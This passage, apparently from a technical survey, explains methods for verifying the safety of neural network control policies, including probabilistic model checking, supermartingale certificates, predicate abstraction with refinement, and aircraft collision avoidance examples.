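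The tool can also write a separate program for each sequence of outcomes. On the lake, this was much faster for safety claims of six or more steps. The robot starts on one tile, so each sequence leads to one exact tile, and the tool could discard every program before calling the solver. The single program has to bound the state for every possible slip at once. If the robot tries to move down from tile 5, it may land on 4, 6 or 8. The model represents a tile as nine numbers, one of which is 1, and the smallest box around these three tiles also contains points where the robot is on all three at once or on none.

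The single program was usually faster on VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. At each step, the solver picks one of three accelerations between a quarter and a third of the acceleration of gravity. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other one. It did so for all ten steps when it started out descending at 19.5 feet per second. At 22.5 feet per second, the solver found a run in which the pilot always picks the weakest acceleration and the gap shrinks to 97.7 feet after three steps. With the strongest acceleration and the same advice, the gap in this run would have stayed above 105 feet. As with Pensieve's grid of download times, the proofs don't cover accelerations between the three the solver can pick.

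### Giving each slip a probability

Now let the robot go straight, slip left or slip right with probability $1/3$ each, independently of earlier steps. With a fixed policy, the lake becomes a Markov chain. The probability $p_k(s)$ of falling within $k$ steps from tile $s$ is the average over the three possible next tiles:

$$p_k(s)=\tfrac13\big(p_{k-1}(s_1)+p_{k-1}(s_2)+p_{k-1}(s_3)\big),$$

with $p_k=1$ in a hole, $p_k=0$ on the goal, and $p_0=0$ on every other tile.

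For the hasty policy, the probability of falling from tile 1 is $1/9$ within two steps, $4/27$ within three and about 0.289 within ten, and it approaches $3/8$ as the number of steps grows. The engineer can compare these probabilities with an acceptable failure rate, whereas the verdict "unsafe" would be the same even if a fall happened once in a million runs.

The careful policy has zero probability of falling, which the free-choice proof had already established without using probabilities. When chance is modelled as free choice, the claim that the policy always reaches the goal within $k$ steps is false for every $k$, but with probabilities, the policy reaches the goal within ten steps with probability 0.384, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of steps grows.

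### Dependence between steps

Multiplying $1/3$ by $1/3$ to get $1/9$ is correct only if the outcomes of the two steps are independent. Suppose instead that the outcomes repeat in a fixed order of a straight step, a slip to the robot's right, and a slip to its left. If the first outcome is equally likely to be any of the three, each outcome still has probability $1/3$ at every step. But whenever the hasty robot walks straight from 1 to 4, it then slips into the hole, so it falls within two steps with probability $1/3$. If every step instead repeats the first outcome, the robot never falls.

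Free choice includes all these sequences, so a free-choice proof holds however the steps depend on each other. A proof that multiplies probabilities needs the steps to be independent, or the model to specify how they depend on each other. The modeller can specify a dependence by adding the last slip to the state and making the probabilities of the next slip depend on it.

### Cutting off unbounded noise

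Many models of physical noise have no upper limit. A normal (Gaussian) distribution, for example, allows arbitrarily large gusts of wind, though they are extremely rare. If the solver could pick any of them, it could usually reach a bad state in one step, and every query would be SAT. Modellers therefore cut the noise off, often at three standard deviations.

A normally distributed disturbance exceeds this limit with probability 0.0027 per step. Over 50 independent steps, the probability that it does so at least once is

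$$1-(1-0.0027)^{50}\approx 0.126.$$

The assumption behind the proof thus fails in about 12.6% of runs. An UNSAT answer still guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most about 12.6%, because a run can reach a bad state only if the noise exceeds the limit at some step. The actual probability may be far lower.

Adding up the 50 probabilities gives an upper bound of 13.5%, which holds even if the steps are not independent. Two independent disturbances per step raise the 12.6% to 23.7%. Moving the limit out to 4.3 standard deviations reduces the figure for one disturbance per step to less than 0.1%, but the proof must then cover larger gusts and may fail.

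### Markov decision processes over boxes of states

A pendulum has infinitely many possible starting states, each with its own probability of failure, so the calculation for the lake cannot cover them one by one. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into boxes, which they call abstract states, and build a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP extends a Markov chain by allowing a choice between several options in each state, each with its own probabilities for the next state. In planning, the agent chooses. Here the policy is already fixed, and the choice represents the verifier's uncertainty about where in the box the true state lies.

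The only randomness in these experiments comes from actuator faults. With probability 0.2, an action "sticks" and the machine executes it twice. The method, MOSAIC, starts with a box of initial states and splits it into pieces on which the policy always takes the same action. To find these pieces, it gives the network an extra output that is negative exactly where the policy takes a given action. It then bounds this output over the box, and halves the box if the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive.

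For each piece, MOSAIC computes two boxes, one containing every possible next state if the action executes once and the other if it executes twice. The MDP moves to the first box with probability 0.8 and to the second with probability 0.2. A box that touches the failure region counts as failed. The highest probability of failure over all choices is an upper bound for every state in the starting box. If one piece fails only when the action executes twice and the other never fails, the bound for the whole box is 0.2. If a bound is too high, MOSAIC splits the starting box and recomputes.

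Bacci and Parker applied MOSAIC to a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, over seven steps, and mapped the resulting bounds across the starting states. For part of the pendulum's starting region the bound is zero, so the policy is safe there even if every action sticks. The pendulum's MDP grew from about 160,000 abstract states to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting. The computation took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart.

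### Randomised policies and interval probabilities

A randomised policy gives each action a probability and draws one at random. Its network usually produces a score $z_i$ for each action, which the softmax function turns into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

Free choice works badly for policies that sample actions from a softmax. Every action has a nonzero probability, so a sound free-choice model has to let the solver take any action in any state, which means the policy no longer affects the result.

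*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) keeps the probabilities. Because these vary from state to state within a region, it uses an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. To compute the bounds, it uses a mixed-integer program to find the lowest and highest value of each score over the region. The upper bound on $p_j$ combines the highest $z_j$ with the lowest values of the other scores, and the lower bound does the reverse.

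If $z_1$ lies between 1 and 2 and $z_2$ lies between 0 and 1, the probability of action 1 is at least $e/(e+e)=0.5$ and at most $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx0.881$. The formula printed in the paper appears to contain a misprint. It uses one minus the lowest score for the other actions instead of the lowest score itself, which would give an upper bound of only 0.731 here.

To find the highest probability of failure, the tool works backwards from the last step and gives the worst next regions as much probability as the intervals allow. If action 1 leads to a region with a failure bound of 0.3, action 2 leads to one with 0.1, and the intervals allow action 1 a probability of at most 0.881, the current region's bound is $0.881\cdot0.3+0.119\cdot0.1\approx0.276$. When the intervals are wider than a chosen threshold, the tool splits the region.

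The bounds depend heavily on how the tool draws and merges regions. Besides boxes, it can use octagons, which add diagonal sides. It can also save time by merging a new region into an older one that contains it. The table shows some results. The threshold is the widest probability interval that the tool accepts.

| Benchmark | Steps | Regions | Threshold | Merging | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
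| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0.0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The two bounds for the bouncing ball describe the same system, whose true probability of failure is zero. The 0.63 bound comes entirely from loose regions. For cruise control, the true probability is at most 0.031, but the method provides no useful lower bound, so it might also be zero. In all these experiments, the environment was deterministic and only the policy acted at random.

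### Replacing a randomised policy by its most likely action

*Verified Probabilistic Policies* avoids the simpler approach of replacing a randomised policy with one that always takes the most likely action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes an earlier tool that takes this approach, and proposes a method that verifies the policy with its actual probabilities.

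On the lake, suppose the policy goes up from tile 4 with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and otherwise acts like the careful policy. Its most likely actions are those of the careful policy, which never falls, but the randomised policy eventually falls with probability $3/14$, or about 0.214. Considering only the most likely actions can also overstate the risk. If the policy instead goes right with probability 0.6, its most likely actions are those of the hasty policy, which falls with probability 0.375, while the randomised policy falls with probability 0.281.

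The simplification is correct if the deployed program also always takes the most likely action. Some engineers train a policy with random actions so that it explores, then switch the randomness off.

### Supermartingale certificates

The methods so far cover a fixed number of steps. A supermartingale certificate can bound the probability of failure over any number of steps by assigning a value to every state. The values must not be negative, and from each state outside the goal and the bad region, the expected next value must be no higher than the current one. If every bad state has a value at least $\beta$ times the starting value, the probability of ever reaching one is at most $1/\beta$. If the probability were higher, the bad runs alone would raise the expected value above the starting value.

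For the hasty policy on the lake, these values form a certificate:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 |

From tile 1, the robot stays or moves to 4 or 2, and the values of these tiles, 6, 8 and 4, average 6. From tile 4, it moves to 5, 1 or the hole, whose values, 2, 6 and 16, average 8. The other tiles work the same way. The start has value 6 and the holes have value 16, so the probability of ever falling is at most $6/16=0.375$. Here the bound equals the exact probability, but a certificate generally gives a looser bound.

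Checking a certificate involves only one step from each state, so the proof needs only one copy of the policy, however long the system runs. It is hard to find the values and, when the state is continuous, to check the condition at infinitely many states. Recent methods train a second neural network to produce the values.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, check such a network at grid points and use a bound on how fast the functions can change between those points. If the expected decrease can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and every state lies within distance $r$ of a grid point, then a decrease of at least $Kr$ at each grid point is enough. Other methods use a logical solver, or split the state space until the bounds are tight enough.

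Certificates also exist for reaching a goal while avoiding a bad region. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses one for systems that move continuously under random disturbances, based on a 2025 theorem by Neustroev and colleagues. The certificate guarantees that the system reaches the goal before the bad region with probability at least $1-1/\beta$, so a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=100$. The paper points out that many existing policies do not reach high enough probabilities, and that engineers then retrain and recheck them without knowing what to improve. It proposes training the policy together with its certificate.

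### When the probabilities are uncertain

The certificate for the lake depends on exact probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability of slipping to each side, so the robot goes straight with probability $1-2q$. If $q$ is 0.3 instead of $1/3$, the expected next value from tile 1 is 6.2, which exceeds 6. If $q$ is above $1/3$, the condition fails on tile 4. Engineers estimate such probabilities from test runs and at best know a range.

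Suppose $q$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. An interval MDP allows $q$ to take a different value at every step. The hasty policy's probability of eventually falling is then highest, at 0.779, when the robot slips little on tile 1, which takes it to tile 4 more often, and slips a lot on tile 4. If the ice is equally slippery everywhere and $q$ has a single unknown value, the worst case is about 0.377, at $q\approx0.32$. Testing only the two ends of the range would miss this maximum, because the probability is 0.268 at $q=0.2$ and 0.303 at $q=0.4$.

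The interval bound is sound in both situations, and also when steps depend on each other, as long as the probabilities at each step, given everything that has happened so far, stay within their intervals. If every interval runs from 0 to 1, the worst-case probability of falling is 1, and the model permits the same runs as free choice.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) covers the case where one unknown value applies to the whole run. It adds the unknown parameter, such as a probability, to the state as a variable that never changes. Ordinary certificates then apply, and their values may depend on the parameter. According to the paper, these are the first algorithms of this kind for continuous states and actions. They require polynomial dynamics, and the experiments use random walks, not neural policies.

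Their basic question is whether a suitable policy exists for each parameter value. This is also easier to answer than the question about a trained network, because the policy can change with the value. On the lake, a robot that knew how slippery the ice was could choose its route accordingly, but a trained policy that receives only the robot's position has to work for every value in the range.

The true dynamics may also lie outside the range or change after deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that tests whether a system's certificate still holds while the system runs. The certificate's value may rise by chance in a single step, so the monitor bets on rises and tracks its winnings over many steps. It starts with one unit of money. When the robot leaves tile 1 and the monitor stakes half its money, a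 move to tile 4 multiplies the money by $7/6$, a move to tile 2 multiplies it by $5/6$, and staying changes nothing. If the model is right, the monitor gains nothing on average. It raises an alarm when its money reaches 20 units, which happens with probability at most 5% over the whole run if the certificate holds.

However, the monitor can miss small changes. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a linear controller by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step. Each of three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened the controller by 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. In a building whose heating lost 8% of its output, the condition failed only in some states. The version that gives more weight to past observations from similar states raised an alarm in all 50 runs,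 after a median of 3,043 observations, while the other two raised none. Such delays may be acceptable for a heating system that runs for months, but a robot on the lake would reach the goal or a hole long before the alarm.

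## Learned planning policies: detecting and removing spurious counterexamples

Frozen Lake has nine tiles, few enough to check one by one. Other planning problems, such as stacking blocks or loading a truck, also have finitely many states, but usually far too many to list. A verifier can instead merge states into groups and search the much smaller graph of groups. Merging makes the model an over-approximation, so some unsafe paths in the graph may be spurious.

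### Merging states that agree on a few facts

*Predicate abstraction* groups states by which of a few conditions, called predicates, they satisfy. Each group, or abstract state, is a node in a graph. The graph has an edge from group $A$ to group $B$ if at least one state in $A$ has a transition into $B$, so every real run follows a path in the graph. If no path leads from a group with a starting state to a group with a bad state, the system is safe for any number of steps.

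Suppose a robot moves along positions 0 to 5, starting at $x=0$, and $x=5$ is unsafe. Its policy moves it right at 0, 1, 2 and 4 and otherwise keeps it in place, so the robot walks to 3 and stops there. The single predicate "$x\ge5$" puts positions 0 to 4 in one group and position 5 in another. The graph has an edge from the first group to the second because a robot at 4 would move to 5. The start is in the same group as 4, so the graph contains an unsafe path, although the robot never reaches 4.

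Adding the predicate "$x\ge4$" separates position 4 from positions 0 to 3. The robot could reach 4 from the lower group only by moving right at 3, where the policy makes it stay. This removes the unsafe path and proves the policy safe.

Ordinary predicate abstraction could not produce this proof, because it leaves out the policy and keeps every move that the environment allows, including a move right at 3. More predicates would not help, since a robot that always moved right would reach 5.

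### Asking the network about one edge at a time

*Policy predicate abstraction*, which Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) introduced in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, keeps an edge only if the policy takes it somewhere in the group. For an action $a$, the edge from $A$ to $B$ exists if

$$\exists s\in A,\;s'\in B:\quad \pi(s)=a\;\text{ and }\;a\text{ can lead from }s\text{ to }s'.$$

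Suppose $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers from 0 to 5, the only predicate is "$x\ge y$", and an action lowers $x$ by 1 whenever $x\ge y$. An edge from "yes" to "no" requires a state with $x\ge y$ and $x-1<y$, such as $x=y=1$. Under the policy, the network must also score this action higher than every other action in the same state.

The tool sends this query to Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks. Marabou works with real numbers, but the states in these problems consist of whole numbers. If Marabou finds no solution, the edge does not exist. If it returns a fractional value such as $x=2.5$, the tool runs the query again, once with $x\le2$ and once with $x\ge3$, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out. Accepting fractional solutions would also be sound, since it could only add edges.

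Each question contains a single copy of the network, however long the runs are, whereas a $k$-step query contains $k$ copies. However, there are many more questions, because $n$ predicates can produce up to $2^n$ groups. Using fewer predicates reduces the number of groups, but each question then covers a larger region of the network's inputs and takes longer to answer. Vinzent and colleagues found that verification was fastest with an intermediate number of predicates. With fine groupings, verification was sometimes faster with the policy than without it, because a fixed policy reaches far fewer states.

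The predicates for these experiments were chosen by hand. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises this as extra work for the tester and notes that the method also needs a formal model of the planning problem. A later version of the tool finds the predicates automatically but still needs the model.

### The refinement loop

The later version uses counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, usually shortened to CEGAR. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) describe it in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. The loop starts without any predicates and repeats these steps:

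1. Search the abstract graph for an unsafe path. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Take the path's list of actions and ask a solver, leaving out the network, whether some run from a permitted start can carry them out and end in a bad state. If not, find the first step at which every such run fails. A transition is missing there, so add predicates that rule out the failure.
3. If such a run exists, evaluate the network on each of its states. If the network picks the listed action every time, the run is a real violation and the policy is unsafe.
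4. Otherwise, find the first state where the network picks a different action. Add a predicate that separates it from a state in the same group where the network does pick the listed action, and start again.

In the robot example, the loop finds both predicates automatically. At first, all positions form one group, which contains both the start and the bad position. Since the start, 0, is not a bad position, the loop adds the predicate $x\ge5$. The next unsafe path is a single move to the right, but from 0 that move leads only to 1. For $x\ge5$ to hold after a move to the right, $x\ge4$ must hold before it. The loop adds this condition, called the weakest precondition, as the second predicate. The third search finds no unsafe path.

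A small change to the example produces a path that includes a move the network does not choose. Suppose a lamp is either off ($y=0$) or on ($y=1$) and never changes, and the policy moves right at 4 only if the lamp is on. The robot starts at 4 with the lamp off. With the predicate "$x\ge5$", the graph has an unsafe edge because the policy moves right at 4 when the lamp is on. Replaying the path shows that a move from the real start to 5 is possible, but the network does not choose it. The real start and the state that causes the unsafe edge differ only in the lamp, so the loop adds the predicate "$y<1$", which removes the unsafe path.

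Vinzent and colleagues call this *witness splitting*. Their alternative adds predicates that separate the replayed state from every other state. The alternative was faster on some easy problems, but witness splitting solved three more policies.

The replay examines only one run for each list of actions. If the network deviates on that run, it might still follow the same actions from another start. Checking every start would take a multi-step query, which the method is meant to avoid. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still reaches the right answer. It never declares a policy safe because of a failed replay, and each round separates at least two states that were previously in the same group. With $N$ states, there can be at most $N-1$ such rounds.

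### Proof rates and running times

The benchmarks were 27 policies, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. In Blocksworld, the policy restacks blocks and must not put too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides numbered tiles and must avoid certain arrangements. In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. Moves in Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle can fail, and the verifier treats each failure as a free choice. Some policies also receive a running count of the cost of moving each block or tile. With witness splitting and a limit of 12 hours, the times in seconds were:

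| Problem | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 | 13 | 82 |
| 6 blocks | 255 | 281 | 5,934 |
| 8 blocks | 29,156 | timeout | timeout |
| 8-puzzle | 281 (unsafe) | 39,868 | 42,286 |
| 4 blocks, with costs | 370 | 604 | 25,082 |
| 6 blocks, with costs | 2,413 | 1,324 | timeout |
| 8 blocks, with costs | 169 (unsafe) | timeout | timeout |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | 8,039 (unsafe) | timeout | timeout |
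| Transport | 1 (unsafe) | 64 (unsafe) | 1 (unsafe) |

The loop proved 14 policies safe, found violations in six and timed out on seven. It needed at most 72 rounds for each case it solved. Vinzent and colleagues also translated the policies for nuXmv, a general-purpose verification tool, and ran several of its methods. None of these methods proved any policy safe, but nuXmv found all six violations, which were one to four steps long. Its fastest method was about 10 to 22 times faster than the loop on the three violations outside Transport and more than ten times slower on the three in Transport.

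The 2022 experiments included two simpler methods for comparison. Listing every reachable state took less than a second on a small racing game but ran out of memory on everything else. The other method, a multi-step query, never got beyond seven steps outside the racing game.

A safety proof does not show that a policy is useful. Later work found that the 8-puzzle policies never reach their goal, and two of the 14 proofs are about such policies. The definition of a run makes this easier to overlook, because a run stops when the policy chooses an action that is impossible in the current state, and a stopped run can't become unsafe.

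Running times also depend heavily on chance. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) repeated many of these experiments with ten random seeds while testing ways to choose better predicates by first identifying which variables affect the network's decision. For every variant, the times varied by about as much as their average on at least half of the solved problems. One eight-block policy whose verification had previously timed out was proved safe, but judging by the average time, the original method managed this in only one of ten runs. No variant was consistently best, and choosing variables and split points at random often worked about as well.

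All these proofs treat random outcomes as nondeterministic choices, ignoring their probabilities. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to probabilistic environments.

### Replacing the network with decision trees

The loop also works for policies that aren't neural networks, as long as some solver can answer the questions about edges. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies it to tree ensembles. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether $x$ is below 4, and outputs a number. The policy adds up these numbers for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

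Their solver, Veritas, accepts only a range for each input, but a question about an edge may contain a condition such as $y-x=3$. Jain and colleagues therefore encode the condition as additional trees. Where the condition fails, these trees lower the chosen action's total by at least the largest possible difference between any two totals, so the action can win only in states that satisfy the condition. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but most conditions involve only a few variables.

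They trained the trees to imitate neural policies. The trees usually performed about as well, and verification was often orders of magnitude faster. In several cases the loop proved the trees safe, sometimes within seconds, while verification of the neural policy timed out after 12 hours. nuXmv is more competitive here, and did better than the loop on some problems when the policies could choose only among possible actions.

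As with Carr and colleagues' extracted controllers, a proof about the trees does not apply to the network they imitate. For example, a neural policy for Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, can drive into a wall, but the trees trained to copy it are safe because they turn in the last step before the wall. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of the training.

Turtlebot was also the first test of policy predicate abstraction with infinitely many states, since the robot's distance readings are real numbers. An earlier study had checked only whether the robot would drive forward when directly in front of an obstacle. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls such checks step-wise verification, because they leave out what happens next. Jain and colleagues started the robot $K$ steps from the obstacle and checked whether the robot could ever hit it. For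 a safe neural policy, verification time did not grow with $K$.

The distance readings change nonlinearly as the robot moves, so the model over-approximates these changes with nondeterministic inputs. The refinement loop removes only the false alarms caused by merging states. A run that passes the replay is a run of the model, but the real robot may still be unable to produce it.

### Replaying a continuous counterexample

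The same test works for the multi-step queries in the pendulum section. A SAT answer contains an initial state, a disturbance for each step, and the values that the solver chose inside the enclosures. The replay keeps the initial state and the disturbances but discards the enclosure values. It sets $\hat x_0=x_0$ and computes

$$u_t=\pi(\hat x_t),\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=f(\hat x_t,u_t,w_t),$$

where $f$ is the exact dynamics. If the policy has a memory or receives noisy observations, the replay also keeps the initial memory and the noise. If some $\hat x_t$ is bad, the counterexample is real for these equations, apart from rounding errors. The test takes only one simulated run, but it requires exact dynamics, which a model such as Aurora's history window does not provide.

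A failed replay rules out only one trajectory, and others may still be real counterexamples. Consider the plant $x'=x+u+0.5x^2$ from the pendulum section, with $u=-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a start between 0.5 and 0.75, and the two-piece enclosure of $x^2$. Suppose the system is unsafe if the state can be at least 0.54 after two steps. The solver may return a counterexample that starts at $x_0=0.72$ and reaches 0.5625 by using the highest values the enclosure allows. Under the exact dynamics, the same start reaches only 0.501, so the counterexample is spurious. But the system is still unsafe, because a start at 0.75 reaches 0.543.

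Refinement can miss the real violation again. Comparing the solver's values with the replay shows that the solver set the square of 0.72 to 0.58 instead of 0.5184. Adding a cut at 0.72 makes the upper bound exact at that point but leaves it loose on either side. The solver may then return $x_0=0.742$, which reaches 0.5405 in the model but 0.532 in reality. Only starting points above about 0.748 lead to real violations. Asking the solver for the trajectory that goes furthest into the bad region would have produced 0.75 in the first round, which replay confirms as a real violation.

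With infinitely many states, the loop may never end. Suppose a robot on an endless line starts at 0 and always moves right, and the state $x=-1$ is unsafe. The robot could reach $-1$ only from $-2$, so the loop adds the predicate "$x=-2$". It then finds an unsafe path through $-3$, adds "$x=-3$", and continues forever. The predicate "$x\ge0$" would prove safety at once, but working backwards from "$x=-1$" never produces it. If the line ended at $-100$, the loop would stop after about a hundred rounds.

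For continuous systems, a safety margin can guarantee an end. As in the pendulum section, let $g$ be the largest error that the enclosures add per step, and let $L$ be the factor by which the closed loop can magnify differences. If every real run stays more than a distance $m$ away from the bad region, no spurious counterexample remains once

$$g(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})<m.$$

A loop that keeps tightening every enclosure eventually eliminates the spurious counterexamples, but this argument does not guarantee that result if the loop tightens enclosures only around the latest counterexample, or if real runs come arbitrarily close to the bad region.

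Other verifiers use the loop differently or do without it. CLIPPER refines its enclosures without replaying counterexamples. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a loop that simplifies the network instead of the environment. It merges neurons, checks each counterexample against the original network, and refines the simplified network if the counterexample is spurious.

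### Trainify: training a policy that is easy to verify

All these methods take a finished policy and look for a grouping of states that fits it. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) fixes the groups first and trains the policy on them. It divides a continuous state space into boxes and gives the network the lower and upper limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so the policy takes the same action everywhere in a box. For a mountain car, whose state is a position and a speed, the network has four inputs instead of two.

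To build the abstract graph, Trainify runs the network once per box. It then computes a range for each variable of the next state, with the action held constant, and adds an edge to every box that overlaps these ranges. The size and type of the network hardly matter, because the verifier uses only its output. The graph is finite, so a standard model checker can test whether every run stays safe or eventually reaches a goal. If a property fails, Trainify splits the boxes where it fails and continues training.

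Trainify does not replay counterexamples because, as Jin and colleagues explain, a replay would need the exact initial state, which the abstraction replaces with a box of states. It therefore splits some boxes in response to spurious counterexamples, which requires additional rounds of training. However, a spurious path can no longer come from the network acting differently within one box, though it can still come from merging states or from the loose computation of next states.

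For the robot on the line, if positions 0 to 3 form one box, the policy can't move right at 0 and stay at 3. It might instead learn to move right throughout the box and stay at 4, which is also safe. The proof is then about this new policy, not the one in the original example.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and property on six control problems, and Trainify verified all of them. They also ran Verisig 2.0 on networks with ordinary training, and it verified eight. It returned "unknown" for two, in which simulation found real violations, and could not handle the other six properties, so the comparison partly reflects which properties Verisig supports. On the mountain car with 200 units per layer, Trainify took 29 seconds to verify that the car reaches the hilltop, while Verisig took 3,709. On a small nonlinear system with 20 units per layer, Trainify took 89 seconds and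 Verisig took 4.6. Trainify's times are averages per round of training and verification, so the total is higher when several rounds are needed.

Training on boxes did not noticeably reduce performance. The average reward was higher than with ordinary training in four of ten cases, equal in four and lower in two. The policies were also more robust to small random errors in the state, because such errors often leave the state in the same box.

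The proofs are sound only if the computed ranges contain every possible next state. Trainify computes these ranges with SciPy, a scientific computing library. A general numerical optimiser returns the best value it finds, which may fall short of the true maximum, so a range could leave out real next states. OVERT avoids this by using the solver's proved bounds. Jin and colleagues' worked example has a range that is too narrow. For a mountain car with position between 0 and 0.2, speed between 0 and 0.02 and action 0.001, they give a next speed of at most 0.0165, but their formula gives 0.0189 at position 0.2 and speed 0.02. The error may be in the text rather than the tool, but a range like that could remove an edge that a real run takes.

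Such a proof applies only if the network is deployed with the same division into boxes, because a network that receives the exact state or a different set of boxes is a different policy. Trainify therefore cannot verify an existing policy, whereas Vinzent and colleagues' loop can if the planning problem has a formal model.

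## Aircraft collision avoidance: what the other aircraft and the pilot may do

In most of the cases so far, the policy made all the decisions, but a collision avoidance policy only advises a pilot, who has to carry out the advice. The other aircraft flies wherever its own pilot steers it. Equations of motion don't predict what either pilot will do, so the modeller has to decide what each may do, and that choice can determine whether the policy is verified as safe.

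The policies come from ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. The version for large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, advises the pilot to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for drones, advises a remote pilot to turn. Both choose their advice using a large table of scores that engineers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters. These tables take up a lot of the limited memory in certified avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate them, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

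The systems are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are simultaneously less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The aircraft carrying the system is the *ownship*, and the other is the *intruder*.

Networks trained on an early version of ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still uses 45 of them, with ten properties that give 186 queries. Each property concerns a single decision, such as whether the network advises a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead, and does not cover where the aircraft go afterwards.

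### How a late response uses up the margin

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, 10 seconds from their closest approach. The policy advises the ownship to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second, and the model assumes that the aircraft reaches this rate at once. If the intruder stays level, the ownship passes 250 feet above it. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the separation falls to 125 feet. If the pilot responds late and the intruder also climbs at 5 feet per second, the intruder gains 50 feet and the same advice leaves a separation of only 75 feet, which is below the 100-foot threshold.

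With a delay of $d$ seconds and an intruder that climbs at $w$ feet per second, the separation is

$$25(10-d)-10w.$$

A model that allows delays up to $D$ and climb rates up to $W$ therefore gives UNSAT only if $25(10-D)-10W\ge100$. The proof holds for intruder climb rates up to 15 feet per second if the model allows no delay, but only up to 2.5 feet per second if it allows delays of up to 5 seconds.

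The instant climb is also an assumption. An aircraft that accelerates upwards at 8.33 feet per second squared takes 3 seconds to reach the advised rate, and is then 37.5 feet lower than if it had climbed at that rate from the start. With the 5-second delay as well, it passes only 87.5 feet above a level intruder.

Even the 10-second countdown restricts what the other pilot can do in the model. Models of vertical encounters usually reduce the horizontal geometry to one number, the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and lower it by 1 every second. This is correct only if neither aircraft turns or changes speed in a way that alters the moment of closest approach.

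### Forward from every encounter

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied two open-source systems that resemble early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Akintunde and colleagues also used VerticalCAS in their bounded-CTL experiments.

They divide the possible encounters into small cells and use a network verifier, Reluval, to find every advisory the policy might give in each cell. They then let the policy give any of these advisories anywhere in the cell, compute where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this region. The search starts with all cells at the largest $\tau$ and also lets new intruders enter at the edge of the sensing range. It ends when it marks a near mid-air collision or when the set of marked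 cells stops changing. In the second case, the system is safe indefinitely in the model.

VerticalCAS needed 653,600 cells and about 5.5 hours of processor time for the network queries. HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours. The main results were:

| System | Intruder | Pilot's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Level flight | Immediate, within 5 ft/s² of the assumed acceleration | Safe for unlimited time |
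| VerticalCAS | Level flight | Immediate, within 6 ft/s² | Not proved |
| VerticalCAS | Level flight | Up to 3 seconds late | Not proved |
| VerticalCAS with a limit on reversals | Level flight | Up to 3 seconds late | Safe |
| HorizontalCAS | Straight flight at 185 ft/s | Immediate and exact, at 200 ft/s | Safe for unlimited time |
| HorizontalCAS, retrained | Turns at up to 0.2° per second | Immediate, within 0.2° per second | Safe |

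The tolerance of 5 feet per second squared covers every acceleration in the probabilistic model behind the score table, except when the advisory is "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free to manoeuvre. For that advisory, the model allows 10.7 feet per second squared in either direction, but the proof allows only 8.

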